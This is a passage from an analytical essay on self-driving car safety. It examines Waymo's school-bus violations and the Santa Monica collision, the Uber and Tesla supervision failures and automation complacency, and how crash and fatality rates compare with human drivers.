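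This is a clear decision failure. The cars had no broken parts, and they had often detected the bus well enough to slow down or stop. A rule meant as a courtesy to bus drivers overrode one that protects children, and the designers had not ensured that the child-safety rule would take priority. The courtesy rule had been in the software for some time but caused this behaviour only after engineers changed a different part of the program. Uber's engineers in Tempe had made a similar mistake in how they connected prediction to planning, but that flaw came to light through a death.

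To its credit, Waymo responded quickly. Its own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule.

This fault can't account for all the violations. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, yet Atlanta's count starts in May. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven of those must have had some other cause. The fault also doesn't fit some of the videos NewsNation describes, in which the car drives past the first of the bus's two stop arms and then halts abruptly beside the bus, which looks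 more like late recognition than misplaced courtesy.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks whether the bad behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or not fixed it until the public noticed. If it was new, the company had driven its many safe miles with different software, so those miles were a poor guide to how the current version would behave around a school bus. Judging by the dates above, some of the behaviour was probably old and some new, in which case both criticisms apply.

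### 12 January 2026: the car asks and a person answers

The best-documented violation happened two months after the repair. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not yet give a probable cause, and investigators may still revise it.

At about 7.55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes each way and no central divider. It stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with red lights strobing and both stop arms out. What followed went in this order:

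1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the lane nearest the centre, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three human-driven vehicles passed the bus in the other westbound lane.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human-driven vehicle passed, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
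6. The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
7. A fifth human-driven vehicle, which had been behind the Waymo car, followed it.

Until the fifth step, the Waymo car had behaved better than the four drivers who passed the bus, because it stopped and they did not. This makes it hard to count the incident as a straightforward failure of machine judgement. The car then drove on because a human assistant told it something false. If the software had ignored the assistant, or had never asked, the car might have stayed where it was.

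That doesn't excuse the system, though. The bus was standing in daylight with its lights flashing and its signs out, and a careful driver would have recognized it without asking anyone. The software's uncertainty was therefore a weakness of perception, even if stopping to ask was a good response to it. The system also let the car go on the basis of a single answer from a remote assistant. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could have put it in the path of a child. Waymo's engineers could have required stronger evidence for going than for staying, such as a second opinion whenever the cameras still detected a stop arm.

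The service as a whole failed, because a person made the worst single mistake and the design let it through. The incident is weak evidence that software can't recognise its duty to stop, but much stronger evidence against relying on that combination of software and remote assistance near a school bus. Investigators will need to know what the assistant could see and whether the same thing happened in other cases. Five weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the software or an assistant could decide to pass a stopped bus.

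The five human drivers don't excuse the sixth vehicle either, at least not under the standard of a competent and careful driver.

### Whether the repair worked

The January incident does not show that the November repair failed, because the violation would have happened even if the repair had worked perfectly. The repair stopped cars from moving off to get out of a bus's way, but on 12 January the car moved off because an assistant had told it there were no active signals.

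The Austin district recorded 19 violations in the roughly 13 weeks between the start of term and 17 November, and six in the following 16 weeks, which included the winter holiday. Allowing three weeks for holidays, both periods had about 13 weeks of school, so the weekly rate fell by roughly two thirds. This estimate is crude because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met in either period, but the drop is too large to be easily explained by chance. The repair seems to have helped a good deal but not solved the problem.

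On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem it was meant to fix. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair was complete, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query is the start of an inquiry, not a finding of fault.

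Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that "most" is hard to interpret without a total, which NHTSA has not made public. School officials had recorded 25 violations before the fix, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. According to Education Week (2026), they later recorded six more in Austin and, by January, three more in Atlanta, which makes nine known violations after the fix. If NHTSA's count includes all 25 earlier violations, it must also include at least 26 later ones, at least 17 of which neither district has publicised. Alternatively, NHTSA may have counted differently and left out some of the early cases.

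Most of the violations could have come after the repair even if it brought real improvement, since the faulty release was in use for only about two months and the period after the repair lasted nearly a year. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging for Austin, where cameras catch nearly every violation, but in cities without bus cameras, a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

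The repeated violations revealed several things that reconstructing a single crash could not. They involved many cars on different streets in two cities, so the fault was in the software or the service the cars shared. They were frequent enough to test whether a repair worked, and it worked only partly. They also had more than one cause, which is easy to miss when 25 tickets are for the same offence. The tickets can't be used to estimate how likely a violation is to end in an injury. NewsNation's local affiliate could see children in six of the videos it reviewed, and Waymo maintains that its cars moved cautiously and only when nobody was in their path.

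### How often people do the same

Human drivers in Austin often pass school buses illegally. The school district issued more than 9,100 citations for this in the 2023–24 school year, according to Community Impact (2025). It mailed more than 6,700 citations from August 2025 until its cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, so Waymo's share was under 0.3%.

Waymo also had very few cars. An article in School Transportation News puts the number at just over 100, compared with 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin. By the article's calculation, about one ordinary vehicle in 263 had illegally passed a bus, compared with one Waymo car in four, a rate 65 times as high.

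This overstates the difference, because a taxi drives all day and a private car does not. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars come to 1,000 miles per car per week, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for mileage lowers the ratio to about 16. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles also belong to people in outlying towns who seldom meet an Austin school bus. If that is true of half of them, the ratio falls to about eight. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

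These figures are all very uncertain, but they would have to be off by a further factor of eight or ten for Waymo's cars to match human drivers. Waymo has said that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. It could support this by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have met, which NHTSA asked for in December 2025. A matching number for human drivers would be harder to get, since the cameras are meant to catch drivers who pass stopped buses, not to count those who wait.

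Austin officials also compare how human drivers and Waymos learn. The district told Community Impact (2018) that 98% of ticketed drivers do not reoffend. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that people tend to stop offending after one ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning".

The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that drivers learn from a ticket. If only one vehicle in 263 gets a ticket in most of a school year, nearly every ticketed driver would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing. Waymo's software was driving 100 cars for long hours, so it had far more chances than any one person to repeat a violation. But the complaint is partly right, because a ticket gives a human driver a reason to be careful at the next bus that same afternoon. Waymo's cars could improve only after its engineers had found a cause, written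 a correction and tested it, and the company kept the cars running through school hours in the meantime.

Waymo's managers decided not to pause service, perhaps the most ethically loaded decision in the affair. Pausing would have meant losing about eight hours of service each school day. Koopman lists less disruptive measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to avoid buses. According to the district, Waymo disagreed that its cars posed such a risk. In public, the company usually responded by citing its overall crash record, which is separate evidence and provides little evidence about its cars' safety around school buses.

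### Santa Monica: the child between the parked cars

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned north onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the far side, went round its front, and came quickly into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her with the right side of its front, so she had crossed most of its width. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

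The car did what the Cruise taxi should have done in 2023. It stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane until a remote assistant called the emergency services and then directed it to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car hit the girl at under 6 mph. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the modelled human driver would have.

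Waymo did not publish the model's inputs with the announcement, but one can estimate the human's delay from the speeds. If the car and the human brake equally hard, at 7 to 8 m/s², the human in the model started braking only about 0.3 seconds after the software did. That assumes a generously fast human reaction. Someone who braked half a second after the software would have hit the girl at 17 mph, without having slowed at all. Waymo's claim is therefore believable if one considers only reaction time.

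The objection is that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a federal investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in these conditions and whether it kept to the posted speed limits.

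A short sum shows how little slower would have been enough. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Between the point where the Waymo car began to brake and the point where it hit the girl, it lost

17² − 6² = 253.

A car that starts braking at the same place and comes to rest just short of her therefore needs an approach speed of

√253 ≈ 15.9 mph.

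Below that speed, the car would not have touched her. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied a moment earlier, it would have stopped with about 40 centimetres to spare. The real threshold is probably a little higher, because the impact was at less than 6 mph, a slower car covers less ground before its brakes act, and the girl was nearly clear of the car.

The same reasoning can be applied to Waymo's imaginary human, and the result is less often noticed. That driver brakes later, so some of the distance goes on reacting. At 17 mph the delay uses up 14² − 6² = 160 of the 253 units, and at a lower speed v it uses proportionately less. The driver avoids the girl if

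v² + (160 ÷ 17) × v < 253,

which means approaching at under about 12 mph. Some careful parents do drive past a school at that speed in the morning, but plenty of decent drivers don't, and the law did not require it.

The two sides compare the car with different human drivers. Waymo compares it with a human driving at 17 mph an instant before the girl appears, and finds that the human does worse. Its critics imagine a driver who saw a school, a queue and a crossing guard and slowed down half a block earlier. Both comparisons can be correct. The second seems the fairer test of judgement, since a driver's judgement near a school shows mostly in the approach, while there is still time to act on it. It also suggests a standard that software could meet more easily than people. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes between five and six seconds longer. Because the Waymo car brakes faster,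 it needed to lose only about one second over the same distance.

### San Francisco in the dark

A month before the Santa Monica incident, Waymo's cars had run into trouble by operating too cautiously. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. A little after 7 pm, the company told Mission Local (2025) that it had suspended the service. Cars were back on the road the following afternoon.

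The software was programmed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm before they went. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the backlog can grow. Suppose the assistants can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 come in. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes for an answer. Each car is acting sensibly and would do no harm if it were the only one waiting, but together they block the streets for other traffic and for each other.

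The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Smith also doubts that a car has reached a minimal risk condition in any useful sense if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. If the cars wait for help this way, he says, they arguably belong at SAE Level 3, not Level 4.

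People also drive badly during a power outage, and Waymo blames the outage for most of the gridlock. But unlike a city's human drivers, Waymo's cars run a shared program, which lets the company correct them all in a few days but also makes them all hesitate for the same reason and request help from the same office on the same evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing after an earthquake or during a fire. Something similar happened on a small scale in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a single Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay made no significant difference to patients.

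Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". That is probably the right correction for a power cut, but Waymo had also built its cars not to get in the way of buses, and in Austin that had led them to drive past children. In both cities, the problem was how readily a car should move when it may be blocking someone. The safe choice depends on whether the car has correctly identified what it is waiting for.

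## Failures of the humans who supervise the cars

People often respond to failures like these by proposing that a human watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. The car in Tempe had such a person in the driver's seat, and the car in Austin requested help from a person, who gave a wrong answer. Anyone who uses Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) must also watch the car and be ready to step in. How much protection this gives depends on how well people pay attention to a machine that seldom needs them.

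### Why attention fades

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails. After the Tempe crash, NTSB investigators reviewed the research and found evidence of complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervision tends to get worse as a machine becomes more reliable.

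In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while a program monitored the engines. The volunteers missed many more of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when watching the program was their only task. Someone supervising a car also has only that task in principle, but an hour of uneventful road leaves plenty of time for a second one, such as looking at a phone.

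If a program makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 hours of driving, someone who supervises it for an hour a day will wait more than 13 years, on average, for the first one. Looking away will cause no harm on any trip before then.

Supervisors who relax as the software improves can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a program makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its supervisors catch 95, so five get through. If engineers cut the mistakes to ten per million miles but the supervisors relax and catch only half, five still get through.

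A supervisor who looks up before a crash still has to recognise what is wrong and then steer or brake. The Tempe operator looked up about one second before impact, began to steer just before the car hit the pedestrian, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. She took about 1.7 seconds to brake after looking up, and a car at 44 mph travels 33 metres in that time.

### The operator in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the same stretch of road during her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet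 just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this.

An attentive driver would have had time to stop. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of the pedestrian. That limit seems too strict. The investigators appear to have subtracted the roughly two seconds the car takes to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. On the NTSB's own figures for distance and braking, the driver had about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

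An earlier warning might also have helped. Uber's software sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's own system, which Uber had switched off, would have sounded one at 2.5 seconds, according to Volvo's simulation. If Vasquez had then taken the same 1.7 seconds to brake, the car would have hit the pedestrian at a little over 20 mph instead of 39.

Uber made supervising its test cars harder in autumn 2017. Until then, two people had ridden in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made the recording simpler, but the driver had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the driver stopped watching.

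Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a problem. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them. Finding that many violations with so few checks suggests that phone use was common and that managers had reason to know it. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times with the software on, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

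The NTSB traces these weaknesses to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system. If the driver looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.

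In 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had looked down to read work messages on a company phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, so no jury decided how much of the blame was hers. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

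### When the supervisor is the car's owner

Vasquez had three weeks of training and an employer who could, in principle, check on her, but a private owner of a car with driver assistance usually has neither.

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when his Tesla drove under a lorry that was turning across the road. Autopilot was on, and neither Brown nor the software braked. The NTSB listed his inattention and overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause. It then asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged and to alert one who isn't.

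A Florida jury later divided the blame in a similar case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. As he bent to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was injured.

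In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was $43 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits the total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs dispute this. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

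The two sides disagree about what made McGee inattentive. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla blames his recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). A manufacturers' association has told the court in a brief that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still before the court in November 2026.

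Whoever wins, the case is weak evidence about how well Autopilot drives. Tesla told the jury that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's control of the car's speed. The verdict is better evidence about Autopilot's effect on the driver supervising it, because the jury thought it had helped to make McGee careless.

### Mistakes that leave no time to intervene

Brown and McGee would probably have avoided their crashes if they had been watching the road. Federal investigators are now asking whether even an attentive driver could always correct FSD's errors.

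In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in all. In most, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. The agency accepts that the driver is responsible at all times, but asks whether unexpected moves by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision". In some incidents, the car apparently stopped completely at a red light and then drove off while the light was still red, which a driver who had just seen it stop correctly would have little reason to expect.

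A second investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras FSD relies on. Tesla's software is supposed to detect the problem and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to do so or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

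Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) explains that in March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. If the software can't detect that it is impaired, the driver may get no sign that they need to take over.

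### Vallejo and Fairfield, October 2026

Two crashes on the same California freeway show how hard it can be to establish whether the person or the software was driving. At about 2.35 am on 22 October 2026, a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo. The 26-year-old driver told the California Highway Patrol that the car was in full self-driving mode. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), dashcam video shows the man walking from the right shoulder into the car's path, the brakes coming on and the car veering left. A second vehicle then appears to have hit him.

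It is unclear from the police account whether the driver or the software braked and steered. If the software did, it detected the man and tried to avoid him. If the driver did, the driver may have been paying attention and still not had enough distance to stop. At 70 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop, and it travels another 63 metres before braking if the driver takes two seconds to respond. Many careful people driving unaided might have hit him too. On the present evidence, the crash can't count for or against FSD's judgement.

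Nine days earlier, in Fairfield, a Tesla had driven through the cones and flares of a freeway closure and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, though investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If his account is true, then whatever blame the driver deserves, the software also missed a brightly marked closure and the car's driver monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver.

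Outsiders often can't check such accounts. Federal records from November 2026 list three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged, but the public versions are redacted (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

### Supervisors in another building

Driverless taxis have no one at the wheel to blame, but remote workers still help them. In 2026, Senator Edward Markey published a report on these workers, based on letters to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies. Every company refused to disclose how often its workers intervene, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Only Waymo used staff overseas, and a substantial share of its remote workforce had no US driving licence. The delay between car and worker varied widely, and each company decided for itself how much delay was dangerous.

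The lack of a US licence matters if a question depends on American traffic law, since someone who has never driven in the US may not know the rules about school buses. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so hiring only in the US would not have prevented that mistake.

The refusal to say how often people intervene is the more serious gap. Over a million safe miles, people make 100,000 judgements if a taxi requests help every ten miles, but only 100 if it requests help every 10,000 miles. The first record would mostly be evidence of how well the software and people work together, while the second would be close to evidence of how well the software works alone.

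### Who absorbs the blame

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

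One reply is that an inattentive supervisor is still at fault. Vasquez chose to stream a television show, and Uber had told her not to use a phone. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Police* (2024) reported that police near Seattle arrested a Tesla driver in 2024 after his car killed a motorcyclist, because he admitted looking at his phone with FSD on. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the *Benavides* jury held the driver primarily responsible. Supervisors would also have even less reason to watch the machine if they could always blame it for their boredom.

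The reply is right about these drivers, but it doesn't clear the companies. The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of automation complacency, and these descriptions are compatible. Uber could not have known which operator would look at a phone or when, but it could be nearly certain that some would. An operator's choice to look away and a company's choice to rely on nobody looking away are separate faults, so blaming the operator doesn't excuse the company. The Florida jury divided responsibility in this way, but in Arizona only Vasquez was charged.

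Elish's idea fits better the less the supervisor could have done. It fits McGee's case poorly, since he had taken his eyes off the road and, by Tesla's account, was pressing the accelerator. It fits Vasquez's in part, because she had time to stop the car but worked under a system that made her lapse likely and left nobody to catch it. It would fit best if FSD pulled out on a red light too suddenly for an attentive driver to stop it and the police then charged the driver.

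### Separating the software from its supervisor

Most crashes under supervision require both a mistake by the software and a failure by the supervisor to correct it. The number of these crashes therefore can't show how often the software alone goes wrong. In the example of the program whose mistakes fell from 100 to ten per million miles, the crash count stayed at five, so anyone who looked only at crashes would have concluded that the software had not improved.

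Human supervision can also bias the evidence against the machine. Uber relied on the operator to act in emergencies, so the Tempe car may have responded to one worse than it would have if engineers had built its program to drive alone.

Some evidence separates the software's failures from those of the drivers supervising it. The Tempe logs record the software's wrong predictions second by second, regardless of where Vasquez was looking. NHTSA found that several of the FSD red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Driver inattention does not easily explain repeated failures at the same lights, because drivers can be inattentive anywhere.

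It is useful to know how often humans intervene and what the car would have done if they hadn't. Companies can log every intervention and replay the scene in simulation. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage under FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, which would at least let it compare their crash rates.

The cases are much stronger evidence against relying on human supervision to correct the machines' mistakes. A person can correct a machine only with enough warning, enough time and some reason to be paying attention. Uber's operator had enough time but lacked the other two. Uber later addressed both by adding a colleague in the next seat and a chime that sounds when the operator looks away. Neither change would help a driver whose car starts through a red light without warning.

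## What crash rates show and what they hide

Federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That count means little unless we know how far the cars drove, what counts as a crash, and how often people would have crashed over the same distance. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so the rate is roughly eight crashes per million miles. Many crashes are very minor. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

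### How to build a rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers can only count the kinds of crashes that are recorded for both, which rules out most scrapes. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial knocks to NHTSA. They still report more fully than human drivers, who leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Researchers therefore concentrate on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

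The human benchmark should come from similar roads. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis run, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

It also counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but its crash rate would look twice as high if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

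### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure, because they are so rare per mile. Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is tiny. Now let r be the human rate. If the fleet drives so far that this chance falls to 5%, luck becomes a poor explanation for a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

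n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time, so the paper concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

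The human rate has hardly changed. It was 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), which makes the required distance 272 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five cities by the end of June 2026. It reports driving more than four million miles a week, which would have brought the total to about 360 million by early December. As Kalra and Paddock expected, nearly all of those miles came after release, when members of the public were sharing the road with the cars and riding in them.

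Waymo's cars had, however, been in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two of them, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo car. The third happened in Dallas on the night of 7 August. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reports that an SUV hit a man crossing Maple Avenue and threw him into a Waymo car. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the Waymo car was in the opposite lane and that the man struck its side.

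The Dallas crash and the 2023 San Francisco crash both began with a human driver knocking a pedestrian into a driverless car. In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi then dragged the woman along the street, while nothing in the accounts from Dallas suggests that the Waymo car made a bad decision. A table of crashes would count each as one crash despite this difference.

Whether Waymo has passed the test for deaths depends on how one counts these three collisions. Counting all of them increases the distance required, because three deaths are harder to distinguish from the human rate than none, and the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.75. The human rate must then also include every vehicle in a fatal crash, whoever caused it. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If that holds for fatal crashes, the required distance is about 390 million miles, slightly more than the fleet has driven.

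If we count only deaths that a Waymo car caused, there are none, and 272 million miles would be enough to show that the cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. But that assumes a driver was to blame for every death in the national figure. If pedestrians and others were to blame for a quarter of them, the required distance rises to about 363 million miles, almost exactly what the fleet has driven so far.

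The evidence on deaths is borderline, and one more fatal collision could change the conclusion. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, since it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a reliable comparison and doesn't report deaths separately. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. The fleet would need 44 years to drive that far at its present pace.

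### The newest comparison

Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. These are Waymo's results for the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo cars | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

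The first row represents about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. If we treat the benchmark as exact and account only for chance, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The last row has only three crashes, against an expected 58, so its interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of all their injury crashes.

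The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers, and its results have been fairly stable as the cars have driven more miles. Kusano and colleagues (2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

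### What an outside count found

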